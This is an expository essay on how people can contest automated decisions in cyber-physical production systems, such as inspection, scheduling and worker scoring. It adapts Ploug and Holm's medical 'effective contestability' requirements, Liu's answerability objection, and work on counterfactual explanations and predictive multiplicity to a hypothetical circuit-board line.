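# Contesting Automated Decisions in Cyber-Physical Production Systems

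## Automated decisions in production and the people they affect

In a cyber-physical production system, networked software senses, decides and acts on machines, materials and work in real time. Most later writers start from the description in *Cyber-physical production systems* (Monostori, 2014) of "autonomous and cooperative elements and sub-systems" that connect as the situation requires, from a single process up to a whole logistics network. Such systems inspect parts, predict breakdowns, adjust machines, sequence jobs, and assign or grade work. They can make mistakes in any of these tasks, and the people affected may want to challenge a decision and have somebody reconsider it.

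A decision or system is contestable if the people it affects can challenge it. Writing about medical diagnosis in 2020, Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm added that a right to contest should come with the information needed to use it, which they called effective contestability. In a factory, the requirements would depend on what the software decides, about whom, and how much time people have to object.

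### From sensor to actuator

The loop begins when a sensor such as a camera, a thermometer or a current meter takes a reading. A model uses the reading to estimate, for example, whether a joint is bad or a bearing is wearing out. A rule or an optimiser then chooses an action based on the estimate. An actuator, such as a motor, a valve or a gate on a conveyor, carries out the action, though sometimes a person does so by following an instruction on a screen. The action changes the process and therefore the next reading. Connected Everything, a British research network for digital manufacturing, centres its account on this two-way influence between physical process and computation.

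Fixed automation has feedback loops too. It mainly uses programmable logic controllers, rugged industrial computers that run instructions written by an engineer; Monostori dates the first to 1968. If an oven passes a set temperature, the controller cuts the heater, and it will keep doing so until an engineer edits the program. Someone who objects to the result can look up the set temperature and find out who chose it. In a cyber-physical system, the same action may depend on a model that a developer fitted to past data, on readings from elsewhere in the plant, and on last month's retraining. Often no single number or person accounts for the outcome.

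Monostori writes that cyber-physical production systems only "partly break" with the automation pyramid, the traditional hierarchy in which planning software at the top passes orders down to the machines. The old controllers stay close to the process, where critical control loops need their performance, and the levels above make decisions in a decentralised way. Disputes about learned models are therefore most likely to arise in those upper levels.

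### A circuit-board line

A hypothetical production line assembles printed circuit boards. Its inspection step follows the industrial practice described in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025). Machines print solder paste onto bare boards and place most of the components. An assembler loads the component reels and places a few awkward connectors by hand. The boards pass through an oven that melts the solder, then under a camera. A model scores each board, and a gate diverts any board that scores above a cut-off to a manual station, where an inspector either confirms the defect or sends the board on.

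Many of the diverted boards are fine. Engineers call these "false calls", and they use "slip" for a defective board that a model passes. Pfab and Rothering treat slips as much worse, because the fault carries into later production steps, whereas a false call takes some of the inspector's time. That is a reason to set the camera cautiously and accept the false calls.

Two more programs use the camera's output. A scheduler monitors the flow of good boards and, when rejects pile up, moves the next job to another line and reassigns people accordingly. The other program counts rejects per station and shift and feeds the count into a score for the assembler, which his supervisor sees. Suppose the count includes every board the camera rejects, so that a board the inspector later passes still counts against the assembler. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the camera's data arrive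 first and are the easiest to connect.

### Five kinds of decision

A visual inspection decision concerns a part and takes effect in seconds. The inspector can easily undo a rejection while the board is at her station, but it is too late to correct an error once the board has been scrapped or a defective one is inside a customer's product. Defects are rare on a mature line, according to *UniPCB* (2026), so detectors have few examples to learn from and perform badly on board layouts missing from their training data. Too many false rejects also erode operators' confidence, according to *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026). Pfab and Rothering use factory data to test one remedy, a second model between the camera and the manual station that lets likely false calls through. This frees the inspector's time, but it also means that nobody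 at the station looks at those boards.

Predictive maintenance uses vibration, temperature or motor current to estimate when a machine will fail, and usually produces a work order. The decision is about a machine, but a maintenance worker may have to work a weekend because of it. People often have days to contest the order, and a planner can cancel it until the work starts. Once a technician has replaced a bearing, however, no one can learn whether it would have failed. Research on explaining factory models concentrates on predictive maintenance and fault diagnosis, according to *Explainable AI in Manufacturing and Industrial Cyber–Physical Systems*, a 2024 survey. Process control gets little attention.

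Process control leaves the least time for objections. A set point is a target value for a machine, such as an oven temperature or a conveyor speed. Software can change it and change it back almost instantly, but parts made in the meantime stay as they are, and the damage may take a while to show. *Data in Context*, a 2021 paper on how plant operators reason, takes its examples from chocolate production, where trouble in the moulding unit reaches the packaging machine 20 to 90 minutes later. In another example, slowing a machine too far makes the buffer overflow and may eventually force the moulding unit to stop. An operator who distrusts a new speed therefore has to consider its later effects on a machine elsewhere on the line.

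Scheduling assigns orders to machines and times, usually hours or weeks ahead. A planner can easily change on Monday what a machine will do on Thursday. Changes are harder once the material is at the machine, the tooling is in place, and someone has rearranged their childcare around the shift. Schedules also depend on forecasts, and planners may have information that a forecasting model lacks. Rožanec, Novalija and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications*, developed demand forecasts with data from a European manufacturer in the car industry. They expect planners to adjust a forecast when, for example, an extraordinary event is coming that past data cannot reveal, and they hold planners responsible for the decision regardless of the model's output. They also recommend recording each adjustment and the reasons for it, so that someone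 can judge it later. Their components were prototypes and were not in daily use.

Systems that assign and rate work affect people directly. *Cybernetic proletarianization* (Schaupp, 2021) reports fieldwork in Germany from 2017 to 2019, including a period when Schaupp worked on an engineering company's assembly line. A system there timed each working step in tenths of a second and showed workers their speed against the average so that they would, as a manager put it, "tune themselves". Managers also used it to move workers between stations. At a chemical manufacturer, production machines measured how much of the workers' capacity was in use, and the software assigned extra tasks if the figure fell below 80%. Such an assignment takes effect at once, and a supervisor who withdraws it cannot undo the work already done. A rating builds up over weeks, and correcting it is far easier than reversing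 a dismissal or lost bonus that resulted from it.

The use of such tools varies widely by country. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries about 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90% of firms had tools for evaluating workers, compared with an average of 35% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 11% in Japan. The survey covered far more than factories and counted quite simple software, so these figures don't show how many assemblers are evaluated by a learned model.

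### Operators and decision subjects

The inspector on the circuit-board line is an operator, someone who runs or supervises equipment and receives the system's recommendations or actions. When she disagrees with the camera's result for a board, the board is in front of her, she has the skill to judge it, and disagreeing is part of her job. *Interfacing Cyber-Physical Production Systems with Human Decision Makers* (2017) extends this to operators in general, who once mainly supervised but in such plants have to solve problems and make decisions.

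The assembler is a decision subject because the score is a decision about him, but he may not know that the score exists. The boards it is based on left the factory days ago, the people who can change it are his superiors, and complaining may harm him. To contest the score, he needs a record of many boards and someone willing to review it, whereas the inspector needs a good look at one board. Concerns about workplace data are common. Among manufacturing workers who told the OECD of AI-related data collection at their workplace, 56% felt more pressure to perform because of it, and 51% feared that it would lead to decisions biased against them.

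"Contesting" a decision can refer to a worker who checks a system's output or to one whose work is judged by it, and a single output can involve both. When a system rejects a board, it sends the board to an inspector and adds one to the assembler's count of rejections. If the inspector passes the board, that settles the dispute about the board, but the assembler's count stays the same, and he may never learn that she found nothing wrong with his work.

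Real systems also mix the two. At Schaupp's chemical manufacturer, a reading from a production machine was used to judge the person working at it. *Digital technologies for worker management* (Pesole and Cetrulo, 2024), a study of two car-industry companies, adopts a definition of AI-based worker management that includes data on the workspace and on the tools people use, which on a modern line means data from the machines. A figure for a whole line can quickly lead to scrutiny of one worker, as in a demonstration that the startup Optifye.ai released in February 2025 of software that watches assembly workers through cameras. According to Gizmodo's *Watch This Startup Pitch Dystopian Sweatshop-Monitoring Software*, the video opens with a complaint about 37% "line efficiency" while a man looks at one worker's figures on a dashboard. The demonstration labelled a worker "Number 17", according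 to the OECD's *Controversial AI Surveillance Demo Sparks Backlash* (2025), and the startup's backer, Y Combinator, took the video down after an outcry. A sales video is weak evidence of what plants do. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, 2024) provides firmer evidence from a conventional workplace, where the system centralised knowledge and left workers with less power even though managers did not set out to build a surveillance regime.

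### Explanation, override and review

An explanation is information about how or why a system reached an output. It does not by itself change that output, so the assembler could receive a perfect explanation of his score and still have no way to get it changed.

An override stops, replaces or reverses an automated decision while the system is running. The inspector overrides the camera each time she sends a rejected board on. She doesn't need an explanation from the model, because she can examine the board herself. Her override applies only to that board, so the camera will reject the next one like it.

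In a review, someone with the authority to change a decision reconsiders it after a challenge. A reviewer can strike false calls from the assembler's count, or tell the engineers to move the cut-off. This takes time and a person who knows that the job is theirs. In the OECD's survey of managers, the most frequent concern among those whose firms used such software was unclear accountability when a decision is wrong (28%), followed by difficulty following the software's logic (27%). Supervisors may also have little time. *AI Performance monitoring for factory workers*, Optifye's own launch page, puts the average at more than 50 workers for each supervisor. Optifye uses that number to sell its product, but a supervisor in that position would find it hard to check a disputed score against the boards it was based on.

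Whether a person needs to override a decision or have it reviewed depends largely on timing. The operator must be able to override a conveyor speed that is spoiling chocolate now, because a review next week would come too late. The assembler has no running process to stop when he contests his score, so he depends almost entirely on review.

### Feature importance and counterfactuals

Most explanations in the manufacturing literature, the 2024 survey finds, take the form of feature importance: a list of the model's inputs with the weight that each had in the output. Two methods recur. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records what the model returns for each, and fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the model in the neighbourhood of that one case. The weights are the explanation. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows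 a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It works out how much the output changes when an input joins each possible combination of the others, and takes a weighted average of those changes. The contributions then add up to the output:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the model's output for the case, φ₀ is its average output over a reference set of cases, and each remaining φ is the contribution of one input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that boards get an average reject score of 0.04 and this board gets 0.71. SHAP might attribute 0.45 to a connector's tilt, 0.25 to solder height and −0.03 to the connector's position, which add up to the 0.67 difference.

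For a model that works on raw images, the counterpart is a heat map over the picture. Rožanec and colleagues tested heat maps as hints for people checking the logos printed on Philips shavers in a simulated inspection task. Showing people the most similar labelled image worked better than any other hint. With it, they took 30% longer and missed over 80% fewer defects, though only a few people took part.

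A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change. With a cut-off of 0.50, for example, it might say that the board would have passed if the connector had tilted by two degrees instead of five. Software finds such an explanation by searching for a small change to the input that moves the score across the cut-off. Usually more than one change would work. A little less solder might also have been enough, so somebody has to decide which explanation people see. Rožanec and colleagues want explanations to focus on things the recipient can act on, which narrows the choice but does not settle it.

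The list of weights shows the inspector where to look, and the counterfactual shows how far the board was from passing, so she can ask whether three degrees of tilt matter. But both describe the model. If a reflection made the connector look tilted in the camera image, both would still accurately give tilt as the reason for the rejection. The assembler's case is harder. He might learn that his score would have stayed above the threshold with four fewer rejects this week. That could be true, but it would not help him if the four boards were false calls.

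## Effective contestability as defined for medical diagnosis

Ploug and Holm (2020) introduced effective contestability in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* to address what a hospital owes a patient whose diagnosis involves an AI system. At the time, almost everyone wanted AI to be explainable, but few agreed on what that meant. A review they cite had found 84 documents with ethical principles for AI. Transparency was a common demand, but its stated purpose ranged from preventing harm to supporting democracy, and its intended audience from developers to oversight committees.

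### From explanation to contestation

European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software profiles them, which Ploug and Holm consider rather vague. Interpretations could range from requiring a hospital to show why the diagnosis was the best scientific explanation of the patient's signs and symptoms to requiring it only to say that a machine had reached the diagnosis from health data.

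They choose between these readings by considering what a patient could use the explanation for. The same law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, so an explanation should at least make contesting possible. But they argue that a bare right to contest is "empty", because saying "I disagree with this decision" achieves nothing for the patient. The right is useful only if the patient can demand the information needed to make a case, and that information is the explanation the hospital owes. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues from a legal perspective that the right to contest is more than generic opposition to an outcome or a right to human intervention.

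The argument gives a minimum for explanation, not a complete theory. Patients also ask questions when they have no intention of disputing a diagnosis. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) describe patients who want to know how certain a diagnosis is, patients who are surprised by the result, and patients who suspect that something is wrong with it. The paper connects contestation mainly with the third group. A hospital that met the 2020 standard might therefore still leave some reasonable questions unanswered.

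The standard also differs from "causability", which Andreas Holzinger and colleagues developed for medical AI. Causability measures how well an explanation gives an expert user a causal understanding of the output. Ploug and Holm start from the patient instead and do not assume that the patient needs a causal account.

### The thirteen requirements

A patient might contest four aspects of an AI-assisted diagnosis. For each, Ploug and Holm name the interest that justifies a right to contest and work out what the patient has to know to use that right.

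| Dimension | Interest behind it | Information the patient can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Privacy, and protection from harm | 1. The types of personal data behind the decision |
| | | 2. The sources of those data |
| Bias | Protection from discrimination | 3. The data on which developers trained the system |
| | | 4. Who labelled the training data |
| | | 5. The kinds of bias for which someone tested the system |
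| Performance | Protection from harm | 6. How well the system performs |
| | | 7. The tests behind the performance figures |
| | | 8. The key inputs that led to this decision |
| | | 9. The alternative diagnoses and their probabilities |
| | | 10. The conditions that would lead to reconsideration |
| Division of labour | Protection from harm | 11. What part the AI system played |
| | | 12. What part health professionals played |
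| | | 13. Who is responsible for the decision |

Personal data can be sensitive, old, one-sided or wrong. Suppose a model treats a man as a smoker because of a twenty-year-old entry in his record. If he learns only that the system used his smoking history, he may see nothing to object to, but if he also learns where the entry came from, he can point out that it is out of date.

Bias can enter through the training data or the labels people assign to it. Ploug and Holm cite a study of a widely used care algorithm in which removing a racial bias would have raised the share of Black patients receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Testers can look for known triggers such as gender, age or ethnicity, or rerun one patient's case with altered inputs to see whether the result changes, but no such testing is exhaustive. If items 3 to 5 support an initial claim of bias, the patient has a further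 right to an investigation of their own case.

The list for performance is the longest because error rates alone are of little use to an individual. If a model misdiagnosed one person in twelve, for instance, a patient who learned this could not tell whether he was that person. Contesting a diagnosis on such grounds "makes little sense", the authors write, since it does not identify what the hospital should have considered. Items 8 to 10 address this problem. If the model keeps learning after its introduction, the hospital can give the performance figures from the start of clinical use and from the latest test.

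The last dimension covers how the hospital uses the model in diagnosis. A hospital can use the same software to screen patients, to inform a doctor's own diagnosis, or to produce a diagnosis that a doctor only approves. These uses carry different risks of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and of doctors losing skills they no longer practise. A patient who hears only that "the doctor decided" does not learn how the software was used.

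A hospital must always tell patients that it used AI advice, but it need not give everyone the other items. Most patients will probably be satisfied with their doctor's explanation. If a patient contests a diagnosis, however, developers and hospitals must be able to supply every item. Hospitals must also train staff to help patients see whether they have a justifiable basis for contesting. Items 3 to 7 describe the system and would be much the same for every patient, so a hospital could prepare them once. Most of the others must be prepared for each patient.

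### Simulation, accuracy and double standards

Ploug and Holm make three further claims for their standard, the first being that it is less demanding than "simulatability", one of the stricter definitions of an explainable model. A model is simulatable if a person can take its input and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Nobody can do this for a large neural network, so a hospital that insisted on it would have to give up some of the best models. Most of the standard's thirteen items concern the data, the tests and the people involved, and Ploug and Holm identify item 8 as the one about how the model reached its output.

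Contestability clearly demands less of a model's inner workings than simulatability does, but it is not weaker in every respect. A paper scorecard that adds points for age, blood pressure and smoking is perfectly simulatable because anyone can do the sum. But a person can do it without learning who chose the points, which patients were studied, or who is responsible for the result.

The second claim is that contestability does not reduce predictive performance. A hospital can gather the information for any type of model, so it need not replace an accurate network with a simpler one. Ploug and Holm accept that collecting the information and training staff will cost money. The claim seems right about the model's accuracy, but naming a neural network's key inputs, as item 8 requires, usually takes a method such as LIME or a heat map. In 2025 Ploug and Holm themselves warned that such simplifications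 can obscure how a system works. A heat map, for instance, does not show which feature of the highlighted area mattered. The patient may therefore receive a misleading account of the diagnosis, even though its accuracy is unchanged.

Item 9 has a similar limit. In an example from the same paper, a network gives a 77% chance of one condition, 10% for a second, and 13% for something it cannot classify. Those figures would satisfy the requirement to state alternatives but would not explain why the second condition was less likely, which is what a patient who expected that diagnosis wants to know.

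The third claim, that the standard applies equally to machines and clinicians, is the weakest. Ploug and Holm argued in 2020 that doctors also make mistakes, can be biased, and are arguably black boxes, since nobody can fully replicate a doctor's reasoning. They concluded that doctors should meet their own contestability requirements. These would differ from the requirements for machines, because it makes no sense to ask for a doctor's training data, but Ploug and Holm did not specify them.

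Three years later, in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2023) described doctors quite differently. They wrote that a physician can make every premise of a diagnosis explicit, replicate the reasoning step by step, discuss the reasons with the patient, and reconsider. A "locked" model, which has stopped learning, always gives the same output for the same input, so asking it again is pointless. They therefore proposed a right to a second opinion specifically for AI diagnosis.

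The two descriptions of medical reasoning cannot both be right. Doctors and models might still share a standard if it is understood as a common purpose. Every patient needs some way to guard against a wrong diagnosis, and a patient who can't ask a model to reconsider needs another assessor. But patients would then have a right to another assessor when a model diagnoses them, which they do not automatically have when a doctor does. The argument that "doctors are black boxes too" is therefore not enough to defend the 2020 claim of equal treatment.

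### Contestability by design

Designers were using the term "contestability" before 2020. *Designing contestability* (Hirsch, Merced and colleagues, 2017) described an automated assessment and training tool for psychotherapists, and proposed contestability as a principle for systems that evaluate human behaviour. In Ploug and Holm's summary, developers introduce the system in phases and reward expert users for feedback that improves its accuracy. Users can trace an aggregate score back to the details behind it and record their disagreements.

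*It's hard to argue with a computer* (Hirsch, Soma and Merced, 2018), a follow-up, describes how such a tool works. Ten novice and eleven experienced counsellors each held a mock session of motivational interviewing, a counselling style with an established list of dos and don'ts. The software classified what the counsellor said, counting open questions in their favour and unsolicited advice against them, and calculated scores from the ratio between the two. A counsellor who wants to dispute such a score needs to see which remarks the software counted as advice.

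Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019) argued in *Shaping Our Tools* that contestability has advantages over transparency and explainability for professionals who use decision-support systems, because it keeps them critically engaged with a system's processes and outputs.

Almada (2019) set out the legal version of contestability in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*. He noted that people may lack the information they need to use a right to human intervention, and that the human who intervenes may bring new biases. He proposed making contestability a requirement at every stage of a system's life. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes his minimum requirement that developers build systems so that users and third parties can effectively seek human intervention.

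Ploug and Holm see all this work as concerned with the period before a patient faces a decision. They say it mainly helps expert users and developers improve a system, and does not specify what an individual may demand after the decision. The contrast in timing is fair, but "expert users" is too narrow a label. Hirsch's counsellors were experts, but the software also scored them. Almada was concerned with the rights of data subjects. According to an article in Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, he emphasises participatory design, which involves the people a system is most likely to affect.

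In practice, a patient's right to information about a diagnostic system depends on the records its developer kept. If the developer never recorded who labelled the training data, the hospital cannot tell the patient.

### The answerability objection

A patient could receive all thirteen items, point out a mistake and never get a reply. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* (Liu, 2026) bases its proposal on this gap. Liu distinguishes contestability, which determines whether communication can begin, from answerability, which determines whether an institution has to change anything as a result. Liu criticizes contestability as a later design framework describes it and does not discuss Ploug and Holm, but the objection applies to them too.

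The main example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used for warnings of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Reported values for its "area under the curve" ranged from 0.76 to 0.83. This figure is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing. Outside researchers who tested the model at an academic medical centre found a value of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all inpatients. The researchers published their results, but this did not oblige any named person at the manufacturer or the hospitals to respond by a given date. The manufacturer later replaced the model.

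Item 6 would have entitled a patient to the performance figure, which for most of this time was the flattering one. Item 7 would have revealed which tests it came from. A well-informed patient could then have asked whether the figure held at this hospital, but the list does not specify who would have had to find out.

Liu separates answerability from contestability at four points:

- A named addressee must have authority over whatever the person is challenging, whether that is a record, an alert threshold or the model.
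- The addressee owes a response, with reasons and a review of the evidence. Receiving a complaint and not responding counts as a documented failure.
- Some events reopen a decision even if nobody complains, such as declining accuracy, a change in the patient population or a software update.
- There is a defined route to revision, and the institution records the outcome, including a reasoned refusal.

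Liu supports the emphasis on response with a study of another sepsis system, TREWS, which monitored 590,736 patients. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed an alert within three hours. This is only an association, since quick confirmation may accompany good care in other respects, but it suggests that hospitals can measure how fast they respond and have reason to do so. There is no such evidence yet for Liu's own scheme. The scheme also lacks a rule for dividing responsibility when a clinician receives a complaint caused by the manufacturer's validation of the model.

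### A second opinion as a reply

Ploug and Holm partly answer this in their 2020 paper. Patients are given the name of whoever is responsible (item 13) and the conditions for reconsideration (item 10), and a patient who plausibly claims bias has a right to an individual investigation. But a person can be legally responsible for a diagnosis without having to reply to a complaint about it, and the right to an investigation covers only bias.

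Ploug and Holm's better reply is the right to a second opinion. They define it as a positive right, so the health service must set up a procedure and provide an independent assessment on request, not just leave patients free to look for one. The assessor could be a physician or another AI system, if that system is substantially independent of the first. They suggest that this right and the right to contest may together protect patients sufficiently, even when nobody can explain an AI diagnosis as a physician would explain their own.

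They favor effective contestability over two simpler protections, informed consent and a right to diagnosis by physicians alone. Both let a patient avoid a faulty system but don't correct the fault. A patient who avoids the system also loses the benefits of AI, and as those benefits grow, more people will give up the protection to get them. With a second opinion, the patient can use the system and still check it.

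This largely addresses Liu's first two points, since the health service has to act and the patient receives an assessment in return. A second assessment also has practical force in medicine, because patients can usually decline a treatment they no longer believe they need. The right to a second opinion does less for the other two points. A second opinion may correct one diagnosis but leave the model unchanged, and Ploug and Holm's argument about systematic errors implies that the next patient with the same data will get the same wrong result. A right that a patient has to invoke also does not help when nobody notices the problem. Ploug and Holm would presumably address this through risk-based regulation, which they consider necessary alongside individual rights.

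Time is another difficulty, because second opinions currently suit treatment that can wait. The authors concede that acute care would need a different procedure. A patient in septic shock can't raise a challenge, so Liu would let relatives or other surrogates do so and would allow review after the event.

The reply also changes what effective contestability has to achieve by itself. In slides for a talk in Basel, Holm (2024) listed effective contestation as one of several patient rights, along with the rights to a second opinion and to care without AI. On that view, the thirteen items were never meant to be sufficient by themselves, and the objection applies to anyone who adopts the list without the other rights.

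### A minimum for healthcare

Ploug and Holm are careful about how far their list extends. They compare medicine with court decisions on guilt or liability and with credit assessments. Biased or mistaken software can seriously harm a person's body in medicine and their liberty or economic freedom in the other settings. It can also undermine public trust and increase inequality.

Ploug and Holm consider medicine different because its decisions must serve the patient's best interests, whereas courts and lenders have to weigh the individual's interests against those of society or a company. This contrast is slightly overstated, since hospitals have budgets too, and Ploug and Holm later discuss who should pay for a second opinion and when an insurer may refuse. Still, a doctor who gains nothing from a wrong diagnosis has less reason to resist a challenge than a lender whose profits depend on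 the decision.

They therefore call the thirteen requirements a "minimal, domain-specific and patient-centric" set of conditions for healthcare. They write that one could reasonably argue for stronger requirements where interests conflict, in which case the list might be necessary but insufficient. They do not specify the additional requirements.

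## What information gives grounds to overturn a decision

A patient could receive all thirteen items on Ploug and Holm's list and still not know whether any of them shows that the diagnosis was wrong. Philosophers and computer scientists have recently tried to define what counts as evidence against a decision, and they largely agree that the usual explanations of how a system reached it do not provide enough.

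### Four levels of contestability

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge decisions by the decision maker's own aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and a school wants to fail students who cheated. Someone contesting a bank's decision on this basis has to show that it fails the bank's own aim, but does not have to change the bank's values.

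Their examples are loans and exams, but the notation also fits the circuit-board line. Let y be 1 if a board is defective and 0 if it is sound. Let x be the board's true measurements and x̃ the measurements the camera recorded. A board with measurements x is defective with probability p(x), which the model estimates as p̂(x). The factory rejects a board when the probability exceeds a cut-off τ, say 0.50. With 1 for "reject" and 0 for "pass", there are two decisions to compare:

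d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

The true measurements x justify the decision d(x), but the system makes the decision d̂(x̃) from the recorded measurements x̃. In the table, z is any board whose measurements are within a small distance ε of x̃.

| Level | What is wrong | Condition | Evidence that can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not fit the facts | d̂(x̃) ≠ y | Overruling evidence |
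| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not fit what the true measurements warrant | d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x) | Wrong input values, predictive multiplicity |
| "Somewhere" contestability | The model decides wrongly about some similar case | d̂(z) ≠ d(z) for some z | Counterfactuals or anchors, plus intuition |
| "Somewhere" inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for some similar case | p̂(z) ≠ p(z) for some z | LIME, plus intuition |

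The top two levels differ because using any cut-off means accepting some mistakes in advance. If boards with certain measurements are defective 60% of the time, the factory is right by its own rule to reject them all, even though 40% of the rejected boards will be sound. The rejections of those sound boards are normatively but not epistemically contestable.

Higher levels give stronger reasons to overturn a decision. If the camera recorded the board correctly, the lower three levels are also logically linked. A wrong decision about this board implies a wrong decision about at least one board in its neighbourhood, which in turn implies a wrong probability. The reverse does not hold, which is the difficulty for explanations. A wrong probability need not lead to a wrong decision, and a wrong decision about another board in the neighbourhood need not mean that the decision about this board is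 wrong.

### What explanations and intuition can show

An explanation by itself does not reveal a mistake. The usual hope, which Freiesleben and colleagues trace to the legal scholars Selbst and Barocas, is that people will compare it with what they know and notice a conflict. The paper pairs three explanation methods with three rules of thumb:

- A counterfactual explanation can conflict with the rule that very similar cases deserve the same decision.
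- LIME can conflict with a rule about direction, for example that asking for a larger loan should not improve one's chances.
- An "anchor" is a set of conditions that keeps the model's decision the same, with high probability, in nearby cases. It can conflict with a rule that certain facts are reason enough for the opposite decision.

These rules have exceptions. A bank may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and a very high income may come from unstable self-employment. But the paper assumes the rule is correct in the case at hand and proves that even then the conflict shows only that there is an error somewhere nearby.

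The reasoning is easiest to follow for counterfactuals. Suppose that loan applicants differ in one number between 0 and 1, and that an applicant with the number x repays with probability x. The bank should lend to everyone above 0.5. Its faulty model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 receives a refusal and learns that 0.26 would have brought an approval. She objects that nobody should treat two such similar people differently, and she is right. One of the two decisions must be wrong, but it is the approval at 0.26. Her own refusal was correct. (The paper puts the neighbour at 0.25, where its model still refuses, but the argument works with 0.26.)

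Such conflicts can look odd in real data. Using a German data set of 1,000 borrowers, Freiesleben and colleagues found an applicant whom a model rejected for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted for 1,382. The model was a decision tree grown without limit, and it was right 68% of the time. Approving everyone would have been right slightly more often, since 700 of the 1,000 borrowers were good risks. The example illustrates the logic well, but it is weak evidence of how often a carefully built model would behave this way.

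The theorems concern only what is sufficient to overturn a decision, so an odd explanation may still be a good reason to look more closely. Freiesleben and colleagues call it a very weak signal, arguing that most models are wrong somewhere.

### Wrong inputs and missing evidence

The inspector has a much better case if a reflection made the connector look more tilted in the camera image than it was. If she proves that the connector tilts by one degree, not five, and that the model would pass a board with one degree of tilt, the rejection is epistemically contestable. Her proof assumes that the model decides correctly when it receives true values, and a factory could deny this only by doubting the model it relies on.

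To build such a case, people need to see the recorded values and have what the paper calls "what-if" access, which lets them run the model on a limited number of inputs they choose. This differs from receiving a counterfactual that someone else selected.

Evidence that the model never considered can support a challenge even if every recorded value is right. A student whom a detector accuses of cheating can produce handwritten notes and a version history of the essay. If X stands for the features in the model and E for the extra ones, the evidence is overruling when

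d_X(x) ≠ d_{X,E}(x, e)

New features give grounds to overturn a decision if it was right given the old features but is no longer right given the old and new features together. This condition is based on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that beliefs should take account of all the available evidence. The paper also proves that a decision maker with correct probabilities will, on average, make no more mistakes with the additional features than without them.

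In practice, no model covers every kind of evidence a person might bring, so the student has to explain why the notes matter, and the two sides end up negotiating.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Predictive multiplicity means that several equally accurate models give different predictions for the same case. Suppose engineers train two models on the same photographs of boards, and each classifies 98 of 100 test boards correctly. One relies mainly on connector tilt and the other mainly on solder height. If a new board has a tilted connector and perfect solder, the first model rejects it and the second passes it. The test results give no reason to prefer either model, so whether the board is rejected depends on which one the engineers happened to install.

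Now suppose they train ten such models, and seven reject the board while three pass it. If the measurements warrant a rejection, three models are wrong. If they warrant a pass, seven are wrong. Either way at least 30% of the models make a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a general lower bound:

P(wrong decision) ≥ min(share that reject, share that pass)

The bound assumes that the input values are correct and that there is no good reason to think the installed model is better than the others. It doesn't account for mistakes the models share. If all ten models learned from photographs with the same misleading reflection, they may all give the same wrong answer.

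How much models appear to disagree depends on which ones are counted. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses the common definition, which includes every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's. A looser tolerance includes more models and can only add disagreements. Freiesleben and colleagues instead draw models at random from the same development process, without regard to the case in dispute. Otherwise, an engineer could search for the one model that would pass a particular board.

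*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. One model within 1% of the original model's accuracy gave 17% of people a different prediction. For 44% of people, at least one model within that margin gave a different prediction from the original. The 44% figure counts a person even if only one model gives a different prediction, so it does not mean that 44% of people could show a serious chance of error.

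There is also reason to doubt that a split alone should overturn a decision. The bound can never exceed one half, so it cannot prove that a decision is more likely wrong than right. The 30% in the example describes the process that produced the models, so the inspector cannot use it to determine whether this board belongs with the seven or the three. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taik and Farnadi, 2025) describes such disagreement as potentially harmful in medical or legal decisions but "not inherently bad". Good models should disagree about a board that really is borderline.

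*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) accepts that a rejected borrower may have grounds to question a decision that an equally accurate model would reverse, and describes methods that bring the models' predictions closer together. If a factory used these methods, the inspector would lose her evidence that the models disagree. The factory would have learned something about the board only if new data, and not just an adjustment to make the models agree, had moved the predictions.

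A system can also abstain whenever a competing model gives a conflicting prediction. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) point out in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* that the share of cases left undecided then equals the share with a conflict. On the circuit-board line, the engineers could estimate in advance how many boards they would need to measure again.

Equally accurate models can also put a case in the same class based on different features, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes. All ten models might reject a board, six because of tilt and four because of solder. An inspector who sees a heat map from the installed model and refutes the point about tilt has not addressed the four models that would reject the board because of solder.

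### Contesting a past decision or changing a future one

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard. Under their narrow definition, a decision is contestable if the person it concerns receives information that would support a demand to revoke it, which includes having it reviewed, corrected or rerun. The information has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review but not necessarily enough to overturn the decision.

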